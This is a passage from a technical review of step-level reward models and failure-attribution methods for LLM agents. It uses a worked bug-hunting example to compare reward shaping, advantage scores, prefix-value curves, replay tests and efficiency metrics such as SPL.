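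$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each potential in the middle of the run appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A loop begins and ends in the same situation, so with $\gamma = 1$ it earns exactly zero. With a smaller $\gamma$ and potentials that are never negative, it earns zero or less.

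If every run also ends at potential zero, which is a common convention, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the bonus cannot change which plan is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that any other added reward for moving between situations may make a worse plan optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known faults in reward shaping to bonuses without this form.

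This guarantee also limits what shaping can do for strategy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping leaves the whole ranking of policies by return unchanged. If the outcome reward already favours plan B, shaping preserves that order and may help the agent discover plan B sooner. But if a wasteful success and a frugal one earn the same outcome reward, shaping still leaves them equal.

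*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for agents that learn a table of action values, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the table's starting values. The potentials act as a first guess that experience then corrects, and a bad guess can slow learning. Language models do not learn from such a table, so for them the result is only an analogy.

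Gao and colleagues used a similar cancellation to fix their step scores. They rewarded each step with its score minus the next step's score, so the total is just the first step's score. Combined with a cap on high scores, this brought accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from final answers alone. But an agent still gains only from a first step that looks good, and in the bug example both first steps look good.

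### Scores for the chance of success

Some step scores estimate how likely the agent is to succeed. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that agents need these scores because their actions are rarely just right or wrong. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can usually go back. An agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal.

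Their scores use three standard quantities from reinforcement learning. Let $\pi$ be the agent's usual way of choosing actions:

- $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues as usual.
- $V^\pi(s)$, the prefix value, is the chance of success if it simply continues as usual from $s$.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour at that point.

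The advantage can miss a poor plan even though these quantities take the future into account. For example, an agent that always follows plan A takes only one action in each situation. The average over its actions is therefore the value of that action, so $Q^\pi = V^\pi$ and the advantage is zero at every step, even though the agent fails half the time.

When the agent checks module 1, its chance of success rises from 6/12 to 1 if the bug is there and falls to 5/11 if it isn't. These changes average out to zero, since $\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{2} - \frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{22} = 0$, so they only measure luck.

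The advantage becomes informative once the agent sometimes tries plan B. If it does so in one run out of ten, its overall chance of success is 0.55, so the first step of plan B has an advantage of +0.45 and the first step of plan A has −0.05. Training on these advantages would favour plan B.

This works only if the agent can carry out plan B. Suppose it writes the script, ignores it and goes back to reading modules one by one. It has 24 steps left, enough to read four modules and fix a bug in the last of them, so its chance of success is 4/12. Starting plan B then has a negative advantage, which is correct for this agent, but training on it would steer the agent away from the better plan. The first step of plan B would score better than plan A only if the agent used the script properly in more than a quarter of the runs in which it wrote one.

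A common way of estimating these quantities can also hide the difference between plans. It restarts the model from a given step several times and labels the step good if any attempt succeeds. Gao and colleagues used eight attempts. If the agent reads the modules in a new random order each time, at least one of eight attempts at plan A succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6%. The first step of plan A would therefore almost always get the same label as the first step of plan B, although one plan is twice as likely to succeed as the other. Scoring each step by the share of attempts that succeed would preserve the difference.

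The labels also depend on which model continues the run. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), two models labelled the steps of the same 1,000 mathematics solutions in this way. Their labels matched on only 79% of steps, and matched less often as solutions got longer. A developer who takes such labels from a model other than the one being judged may be measuring what that other model would do.

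Value-based scores still seem clearly useful for choosing between actions that an agent already considers. Xi and colleagues used such scores to guide small agents through a simulated web shop, keeping eight partial attempts at a time. Their largest model succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the scores measured only the chance of success and left out the advantage.

### Decomposition pays late

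Plan B divides the task well, because the script turns a search through 12 modules into a few yes-or-no questions. The agent does the work for this in steps 1 to 6 but sees no benefit until step 9, so a score for step 2 would have to credit a benefit that has not yet appeared.

Simply rewarding preparation would not solve the problem. Suppose the agent writes a script to test half of the modules at a time, but the modules cannot run separately. The first few steps of writing the script might look exactly as they would if it could work. A scorer would need to know whether the program allows such tests, and the agent may not have checked.

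A checklist of sub-goals leaves the choice of plan to whoever writes it, because the list already divides the task in a particular way. If it has one item for each module read, plan A earns steady credit and plan B earns none. If it has items for building and running a test, its writer has already chosen the better plan.

The closest experimental evidence comes from question-answering tasks by Wang and colleagues. When an agent picked each step by its immediate score, its accuracy fell faster the more steps an answer required. Beam search helped only a little, but simulating what would follow each choice slowed the decline. These tasks require following links to an answer, so they test whether an agent can work toward a delayed reward, but not whether it can divide a task into parts.

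### Backtracking undoes visible progress

Suppose the agent reads module 3, mistakes harmless code for the bug and writes a fix. A checklist would now show the bug as found and fixed. When the agent notices its mistake and removes the fix, both items reopen, so visible progress goes down even though removing the fix was right.

Correctness scores have a different problem with retreat, which comes from how developers train them. In mathematics, the training labels often stop at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after that point. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts every extension of a partial solution that contains an error as erroneous, even if a later step corrects the error.

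Yang and colleagues measured the effect on existing models. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some without any errors and some in which the solver had made a mistake and corrected it. They then checked how often each process reward model recognised the solutions as correct:

| Process reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
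| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three models did worse on corrected solutions, though the best of them lost only ten points. Yang and colleagues then trained their own model with two extra labelling rules: a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach. Their model scored 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others, using F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. So part of the problem is a labelling convention that developers can change.

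Another remedy is to judge neighbouring steps together. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one scorer on single steps and another on both single steps and merged pairs, so that a mistake and its repair could appear in the same example. A larger model wrote several candidates for each step, and the scorer picked one. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with the single-step scorer and rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with the merged-pair scorer. The reported figures are all multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had only about 90 problems. The difference was much smaller in a second experiment with automatically generated labels, where the same large model, given 512 candidates, reached 70.0% with the single-step scorer and 72.2% with the merged-pair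 scorer.

Using step scores to choose training examples can also select the wrong ones. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, note that in its private thinking a model branches, returns to earlier steps and revises assumptions, while its final write-up is tidy. They used four process reward models to pick 1,000 of 59,000 thinking records and trained a model on each selection. On one set of competition problems, the resulting models scored between 6.7% and 26.7%, compared with 33.3% for examples chosen by people and 20.0% for a random selection. Most results improved when the strongest of the four reward models scored only the tidy write-ups. Both the backtracking and the difference in format may contribute to this.

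Some reward schemes deliberately penalise backtracking. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has an AI judge label each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error, and penalises every step not labelled "useful". This may teach a model to avoid pointless steps, but it could also make it less likely to backtrack when it should.

Labels from repeated attempts can err in the opposite direction, giving a wrong step a good label because the model later corrected the mistake and reached the answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such cases and does not count them as evidence for the step. The new label is a better measure of correctness, but the original was a reasonable estimate of the chance of success, since a mistake that the agent reliably corrects does little harm.

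These experiments are about mathematics, where a solver who drops a line of reasoning loses only the time spent on it. Fan and colleagues warn that an agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file, which it cannot undo. The experiments also study backing out of mistakes, but an agent that leaves plan A after one module is giving up a method that is correct but too slow. A scorer trained to recognise repaired errors would rate leaving and staying equally, because both are correct.

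### Resource allocation depends on what else the budget could buy

Reading module 1 costs 4 steps. Whether that is a good use of them depends on the size of the budget and on what the agent could do with the steps instead:

| Budget in steps | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 53 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 19 steps, plan A is the better choice because plan B needs at least 20. With 30 steps, plan B is far better, and with 53, both always work. The agent's first action could be identical in all three cases, so a scorer can't tell whether it was wise without knowing both the budget and the other plan.

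Fan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with their neutral label. They found that neutral steps were especially hard for models to judge, partly because the value of such a step can depend on whether other actions would have been enough.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, adds a score for the whole run. An AI judge decides how many sub-goals the task needs, $N_{\text{nec}}$, and how many the agent reached, $N_{\text{done}}$. For a run of $T$ steps the reward is

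$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

The second term penalises long detours, which a label on each step can miss, but it can still favour a lucky run of a worse plan. If the judge counts two necessary sub-goals, finding the bug and fixing it, this term is 2/9 for a lucky 9-step run of plan A and 2/23 for a 23-step run of plan B. The run of plan A receives the higher reward, although plan A is worse, which you can see only by averaging over many runs.

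### What a perfect step score would have to know

There is a good reply to all of this. A step score could in principle measure the best result still achievable, and such a score would capture strategy completely. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest chance of success that any plan offers from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest chance after taking action $a$. Each step then costs

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

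which is its *regret*, the expected result that it gives up. If the only reward is for success at the end, these costs also telescope. Averaged over many runs, they add up to the difference between the best plan's chance of success and the agent's own. For an agent that follows plan A to the end, that is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the step scores would add up to exactly the cost of choosing plan A over plan B.

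Choosing plan A loses 0.5 only if the agent sticks to it. The first step would not cause that loss, because the agent can read for up to seven steps and still have the 23 that plan B needs.

The proof by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this reply. They explicitly do not assume that the step score estimates the best achievable value, and an agent that always chose the action with the highest exact $Q^*$ would avoid their traps. Scoring each step is therefore sound in principle, and the problem is the limited information on which real scores are based.

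That knowledge is hard to get. In the bug example, the description lists both plans and exactly how many steps each one takes. In a real repository, a scorer would have to think of the test script, judge whether the modules can run separately, estimate how many steps the script would take and know how much budget remains. An annotator who reads one run sees only the plan the agent chose. A model that estimates values from the agent's own attempts learns about plan B only if the agent sometimes tries it.

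Even knowing $V^*$ exactly would not catch every wasteful plan, because $V^*$ measures only success. With a limit of 60 steps, both plans always succeed, though plan A takes 31 steps on average and plan B takes 22. To rank plan B higher, the score would also have to subtract a penalty for each step, and someone would have to decide how large that penalty should be.

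## Telling a poor plan from a single bad step

An agent's chance of success from the middle of a run can be estimated by letting it continue from that point many times and counting the successes. This is easier than working out what the best possible plan could still achieve, which nobody can say for most tasks. If the chance of success drops sharply at one step, that step is the place to look for a mistake. If it falls gradually over many steps, the whole approach may be at fault. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* and applied it to failed programming runs.

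### Restarting a run from the middle

Letting the agent continue many times gives an estimate of its prefix value. With $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps and $B$ for the budget in steps, this is

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t)$$

In a failed run the value starts at $V(h_0)$, the agent's usual success rate on the task, and ends at 0. The procedure for measuring it in between is roughly this:

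1. Start a clean copy of the software environment and run the recorded commands again in order. Compare each output and file change with the record, and drop the run if anything differs apart from details such as timestamps.
2. Save the environment at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the end.
3. From each saved point, give the agent its own record so far, with no hints, and let it continue eight times. The task's tests decide which continuations succeed.
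4. Where the success rate falls by 0.25 or more between neighbouring points, test points in between to narrow the fall down, if possible to one step.
5. Increase the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest fall.
6. From the first saved point with no successes, use 24 continuations per point to find where the run became almost hopeless.

Shen and colleagues then fit a curve that can only stay level or fall, because random ups and downs would otherwise look like many small losses. The fit also hides real recoveries, which they found on two curves.

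An older version of this idea comes from mathematics. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sampled completions from the midpoint of a faulty solution. If none reached the correct answer, it searched for the error in the first half, and otherwise in the second. This method depends on there being a clear point after which the solution can no longer succeed, and agent runs often have no such point.

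### Cliffs, erosions and doomed tasks

The drop at step $t$, and its share of the whole loss, are

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)}$$

In a failed run the shares add up to 1. A negative share means that the agent's chances improved at that step. The *concentration* of the loss is the largest drop divided by the sum of all drops, where $\Delta_t^+$ is $\Delta_t$ with negative values set to zero:

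$$C = \frac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}$$

A failure is a *cliff* if $C$ is at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the loss happens at one step. Otherwise it is an *erosion*. A task is *doomed* from the start if the agent succeeds in at most one of eight fresh attempts, because its chance of success is already too low to fall much further.

The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the value stays close to zero:

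$$t_{\text{pnr}} = \min\{t : \overline{U}(h_s) \le 0.15 \text{ for all } s \ge t\}$$

Here $\overline{U}$ is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the value. With 24 continuations, no successes give a limit of 0.10, which passes, and one success gives 0.19, which doesn't. The name is slightly stronger than the definition, since a small chance of success may remain.

### The curve for plan A

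In the earlier example, an agent on plan A has 30 steps. It needs 5 for the fix and reads the 12 modules one by one, at 4 steps each. Suppose it picks the next module at random. After $j$ fruitless reads, it has enough steps left to read $6-j$ of the remaining $12-j$ modules, so its prefix value is $(6-j)/(12-j)$.

| Fruitless reads | Steps used | Prefix value | Share of the loss at this read |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
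| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 4 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.14 | 21% |
| 6 | 24 | 0.00 | 29% |

The largest drop is 29% of the loss, so this is an erosion, and it contains no bad step. The sixth read caused a drop about three times as large as the first read did, but the agent did the same thing for the same reason both times. Each drop was bad luck, since it happened only because the module the agent picked did not contain the bug. The plan was bad because it needed good luck to succeed.

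The curve also depends on what the agent usually does. If it always read the modules in the same order, every continuation would repeat the same failure, and the value would be zero from the start. If it chose plan B, the test script, in half of its attempts, the value would start at 0.75 and fall to 0.50 once the agent committed to plan A, which would be the largest drop on the curve and a third of the total loss. So the same steps can give three different curves, and the choice of plan is visible in only one of them, for the same reason as with advantage scores.

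Shen and colleagues also checked ten of their runs by repeating the continuations with the full budget at every point instead of the remaining budget. If the agent in plan A has read six modules without finding the bug and gets a fresh 30 steps, it can read the other six and fix the bug using 29 of them, so the value would jump from 0 to 1. Such a jump suggests the approach was too slow. If the value stays near zero with a full budget, the agent is probably pursuing something that won't work.

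### Forty-seven failed runs

The agent in the main experiment was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, running in a small harness, mini-SWE-agent. It worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, with a limit of 100 steps. It tried each of 150 tasks eight times. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from tasks it had solved two to six times, since it could solve these tasks but not reliably. After dropping runs they could not replay exactly, they had 47 failed runs from 18 tasks, which they continued 15,576 times in total.

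Of these failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually while the agent was still reading code. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. The point of no return followed the largest drop by a median of 2 steps in cliffs and 13 in erosions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two hand-built agent systems, where the steps that annotators blamed clustered early and were closely tied to the initial planning. In an automatically generated system, the blamed steps were spread out.

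A cliff can also be a failure of strategy. In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the class that contained the bug, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and searched for that class. None of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong explanation and did not abandon it.

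In another run, the agent suspected that a security fix in Python had caused a network failure, and wrote a script to test the idea. Although this step seems reasonable, success fell from 6 of 16 continuations to 2 of 24.

An erosion in the mathematics library SymPy had a similar cause. At step 7 the agent wrongly suspected that a particular function was producing invalid numbers. About two thirds of continuations from that point still succeeded, so the agent often dropped the suspicion. In this run it kept following the suspicion, and its chances declined over the next twenty steps, which did more damage than the initial mistake.

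The shape of a curve therefore indicates which part of the record to read, but not whether a step or the plan was at fault. A reviewer still has to judge whether the agent's choice there was sensible given the evidence it had.

The count of cliffs is also approximate. Four of the 17 started at a value of about 0.12 or less, so random variation could easily have produced their shape. But when Shen and colleagues tested the method on artificial curves, it recognised only 79% of the simple cliffs and mistook 1% of erosions for cliffs. The location of the largest drop is even less reliable. In simulated repeats, the procedure picked the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

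### First mistakes that cost nothing

A common alternative is to read the record and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models do this, then measured the prefix value just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at 4. They also tested ten steps marked by a human annotator, and the chance did not fall at five of them.

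Some of this was to be expected, because about a quarter of the models' labels came after the point of no return, when no further drop was possible. The measurements could also miss drops smaller than about 0.3, since some used as few as 16 continuations on each side.

But a label and a drop also measure different things. The models had to find a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Such a mistake does little harm if the agent usually repairs it, while a sensible step can do a lot of harm if it turns out badly, as every read in plan A does. So the labels may be fair judgments of the steps but a poor guide to where the run went wrong. Anyone deciding what to fix should treat a marked mistake as a possible cause and test it.

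### Failed runs in which every step looks right

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied many more runs but did not restart them. Their collection has 2,518 runs: 1,851 of terminal tasks, 565 of software repair and 102 of biological data analysis. They and the annotators counted a step as an error only if the agent committed itself to something rather than just reading, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. From the larger collection they built Traverse, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a run.

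Annotators found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. The share was 50% in software repair, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in biology. About 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. Rahman and colleagues describe the 588 runs as failures that built up gradually. The labels can't establish that, because in some of these runs the annotators may have missed an error, or the task may have been beyond the agent's ability. But the labels suggest that failed runs made up of acceptable steps are common.

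An AI judge also sorted 6,967 wrong steps into categories. The most common was a flawed high-level strategy, meaning a plan that could not achieve the goal. Needlessly long plans had a separate category. The ranking is uncertain because a second AI judge often chose a different category (Cohen's kappa 0.30). The judges agreed better on broad groups, where reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. This analysis probably undercounts poor strategy because it covers only steps that someone had marked as wrong.

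### Whether long runs derail at one step

Despite the 588 runs, Rahman and colleagues argue that a long run "typically derails at a single step" and that the error affects later steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise assumes that an error in one early decision causes the failure.

Errors probably lead to further errors. In software repair, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Part of the gap may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

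Whether the first mistake decides the result seems to depend on the kind of task. In software tasks, 72% of runs with a first mistake still solved the task, since failing tests often revealed the problem in time. In terminal tasks, only 19% did. The software figure fits the finding that marked mistakes in software runs often did no harm. The curves by Shen and colleagues cover only software repair, so they don't test the single-step view on terminal tasks, where it looks strongest. Rahman and colleagues concede that the idea of a first mistake works least well when a failure builds up over several weak decisions.

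The definition of the decisive step can also make a failure appear to have a single cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, provided that everything afterwards went correctly. In 50 failed runs, it found 381 errors but only one critical error per run, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. Each run has only one critical error because the definition selects the earliest. For example, if choosing plan A counts as an error, the definition would blame the first step, even though the agent could have switched to plan B as late as step 7 and still succeeded.

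Research on multi-agent systems has the same problem. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds that most methods still assume one cause with one effect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes listing several plausible steps, each with a reason, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Listing several steps also seems more accurate than picking one for an erosion, but for plan A the list would include every read and still leave out the plan itself.

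### Changing one action

A more direct test of a suspected bad step is to replace it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored failed runs to the moment before a chosen step, substituted another action and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtracted the success rate of five continuations that kept the original action:

$$\text{repair} = \text{success with the new action} - \text{success with the original action}$$

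The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents had to issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. When they restarted the agents at their first irreversible action, the agents succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action per run. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but five runs failed with every model's replacement. A prefix value near zero therefore means that the agent will probably not recover by itself, but one good action from outside may still rescue the run.

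A successful repair does not prove that the original step was bad. Someone who knew where the bug was could make a run of plan A succeed by choosing a different module for one of the reads, but this would not improve the plan. Canale and Soulis also left out runs that reached their step limit, reasoning that a single intervention cannot repair inefficiency. Their test is therefore suited to finding a wrong or missing action but reveals little about wasteful plans.

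In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent redo the same decision many times, rather than supplying a better one. Everything after that decision also changes, so redoing a harmless early step can appear to rescue the run. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. For plan A that would be the sixth read, which was no worse than the other five. A second method divides the blame among steps that cause a failure only in combination, and would spread it over all six reads. Shah has checked both methods only on small artificial examples with known answers.

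### How far to trust the curves, and what they cost

Shen and colleagues repeated their study with Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model that solved 34% of attempts, compared with 68% for the first model. Of 60 failed runs, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosions, and the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 27% of the way through the run. The chance of success did not fall at 63% of the marked mistakes. However, 58% of the continuations ran out of steps, so much of the decline may come from having fewer steps left. Both models belong to the same family and used the same harness and benchmark, so the proportions may be quite different for other agents.

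Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of 94 runs, because the others had printed values that changed between executions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, agree that claims about what caused a failure need reruns, but they show that a restored copy can look identical to the original and still behave differently. In a test environment where tools failed at random, copies diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% did, because the copies had not saved the position in the random number sequence. The final grade never changed, and prefix values are averages over many continuations, which don't require identical replays, so this is probably a smaller problem for them than for claims about one exact sequence of events.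 None of these methods works directly on an agent that has sent real emails or spent real money.

The main obstacle is the number of continuations required. A full curve took 331 on average, about 55 of which only tested the marked mistakes. Running hundreds of continuations may be acceptable in research or for a recurring failure, but not for every failed run.

A smaller first test is to run the task from scratch eight times. If the agent succeeds several times, a few dozen continuations from two or three points in the original run will show roughly when its chances of success fell. Repeating the continuations from the latest point with a full budget will then help distinguish a slow plan from a wrong one. Shen and colleagues also found that such measurements can help decide when to restart a run.

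If nearly all the fresh attempts fail, a curve adds no information. This is the usual case. The success counts that Shen and colleagues report imply about 380 failures in their 1,200 original attempts, and about 280 of those failures were on tasks that the agent solved at most once in eight tries. Some of those tasks may have been too hard, and on others the agent may have chosen the same poor plan every time. Rerunning the agent cannot distinguish these cases, because that requires trying a different way of doing the task.

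## Comparing the agent's strategy with another solution

A plan is wasteful or short-sighted only compared with something else the agent could have done. In the bug example, reading the modules one by one looks diligent until someone thinks of the test script. To judge a strategy, a reviewer needs a *reference solution*, which is another way of doing the same task. Reference solutions can come from several places, and the same run can look good or bad depending on which one the reviewer picks.

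### Where to get a reference solution

| Reference | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's solution | Where the work had to end up | The expert may have known more, and other good solutions look wrong |
| The shortest known solution | That a cheaper way exists | It may have been lucky, or a cheat |
| Other runs by the same agent | That this agent can do better | Every run may share the same fault |
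| A run by a stronger agent | A plan the agent never tries | The weaker agent may be unable to carry it out |
| A computed optimum | How far the run was from the best possible | Few tasks have one, and it may ignore some costs |

For programming tasks, the usual reference is the expert's patch, the code changes that fixed the problem in the original project. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 runs with such patches. If $F^*$ is the set of files the expert changed and $F$ the set the agent opened, they computed

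$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F^* \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F^* \cap F|}{|F^*|}$$

An agent that opens ten files, including the only one that needed changing, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Kim and colleagues calculated the same two measures for the functions the agent read and the functions it edited.

Low precision can be a sign of an unfocused search. But a patch contains only the expert's final changes, not the search that led to them, so it is little help in judging how much work a good search would have taken. Comparing a run with the patch also leaves many failures unexplained. On SWE-bench Verified, with two of the harnesses, GPT-5 and the more capable Qwen3 models edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs but still got the fix wrong. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the expert's patch and later overwrote it.

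The shortest known solution is easy to find when many agents have tried a task, but someone should read it before using it as a standard. It may have been short by luck, like the 9-step run of plan A, which was short only because the bug was in the first module. It may also have used a shortcut that the task was not supposed to offer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the public copies of one programming benchmark contained the projects' later history, which raised some models' success rates by up to 6.9%. An agent that finds the answer in that history could finish in very few steps.

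Other runs by the same agent are a fair reference in one respect, because they show what the agent can do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model go through successful and failed runs step by step, find where their actions and reasoning diverge, and look for recurring patterns. This can't reveal a fault that all the runs share. If the agent always reads the modules one by one, for example, its best run uses the same strategy as the others and only had better luck. Kim and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5 feedback based on agreement among parallel runs instead of the expert's patch. GPT-5's success rate rose by 3 percentage points over 500 tasks, which may be chance (p = 0.08).

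A stronger agent may find a plan that the weaker one never tries, but that plan may depend on skills the weaker one lacks, such as using the test script properly. It is worth running the weaker agent with that plan a few times before concluding that the agent should have chosen it.

For some tasks, a program can compute the best solution. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) has agents travel through the game Minecraft in 180 tasks, and uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to find a reference route for each. The comparison is still approximate, because the algorithm uses a simplified grid of positions and the benchmark records the agent's position only about once a second. The shortest route may also be the wrong standard. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that a robot's shortest path can be much slower than a longer one with gentler turns, and that a measure of distance ignores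 pauses. For most office work or programming, nobody can compute the best solution.

### Three measures and a worked example

The *step ratio* is the number of steps the agent took divided by the number in the reference. Another common measure is the share of tasks that the agent completed within the reference's number of steps. A third comes from robot navigation, where *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

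$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all tasks } i \text{ of } \; S_i \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path. For agents that do not move through space, one can count steps instead.

The bug example shows how much the measure and the reference matter. With a limit of 30 steps, plan A succeeds half the time, taking 9 to 29 steps when it does. Plan B always succeeds, in 20 or 23 steps. Someone who knows which module contains the bug needs 9 steps, 4 to read the module and 5 to fix the bug. Someone who doesn't know and uses the test script needs at most 23.

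| Measure | Plan A, reference of 9 | Plan B, reference of 9 | Plan A, reference of 23 | Plan B, reference of 23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average step ratio, successful runs | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Success within the reference steps | 8% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| SPL, counting steps | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The step ratio favours plan A with both references, because it covers only successful runs and plan A succeeds only when it is lucky. The rate of success within the reference's number of steps favours plan A when the reference was made with knowledge of where the bug is, and plan B when it wasn't. SPL ranks plan B higher with both references, because it counts every failure as zero.

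SPL alone is still ambiguous. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an example in which one agent takes the best route but fails half the time, another always succeeds but takes a route twice as long as necessary, and both score 0.5. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate alongside SPL.

Score per step is a cruder measure that can be used without a reference solution. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, calculates it by dividing the agent's checklist score by the number of steps it took. This can be used to compare two agents on the same tasks, but it doesn't show whether either was close to a good solution. It can also reward stopping early. An agent that completes half the checklist in 10 steps gets 0.05 per step, while one that completes the whole checklist in 30 steps gets 0.033.

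### How agents compare with people

Most published ratios are for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) provides reference solutions for the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need, checked each other's solutions, and carried them out to confirm they worked. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but avoided scripts, because a typical user wouldn't write one. The exceptions were tasks about the operating system itself and tasks whose source mentioned a script.

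One study counted steps in two ways. The first counted every action as a step, and the second grouped all the actions a person could perform from the same view of the screen into one step. For spreadsheet tasks, grouping reduced the average from 13.2 steps to 4.5. The ratio of an agent's steps to another solution's is therefore of little use unless both are counted in the same way.

The latest version of the paper reports that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. An earlier version gave 1.4 to 2.7. The new figures are not plain step ratios, because they come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its *weighted efficiency scores* of 15.6% and 9.6%. That score is

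$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t\,\frac{t_{\text{human}}}{t_{\text{agent}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar t_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

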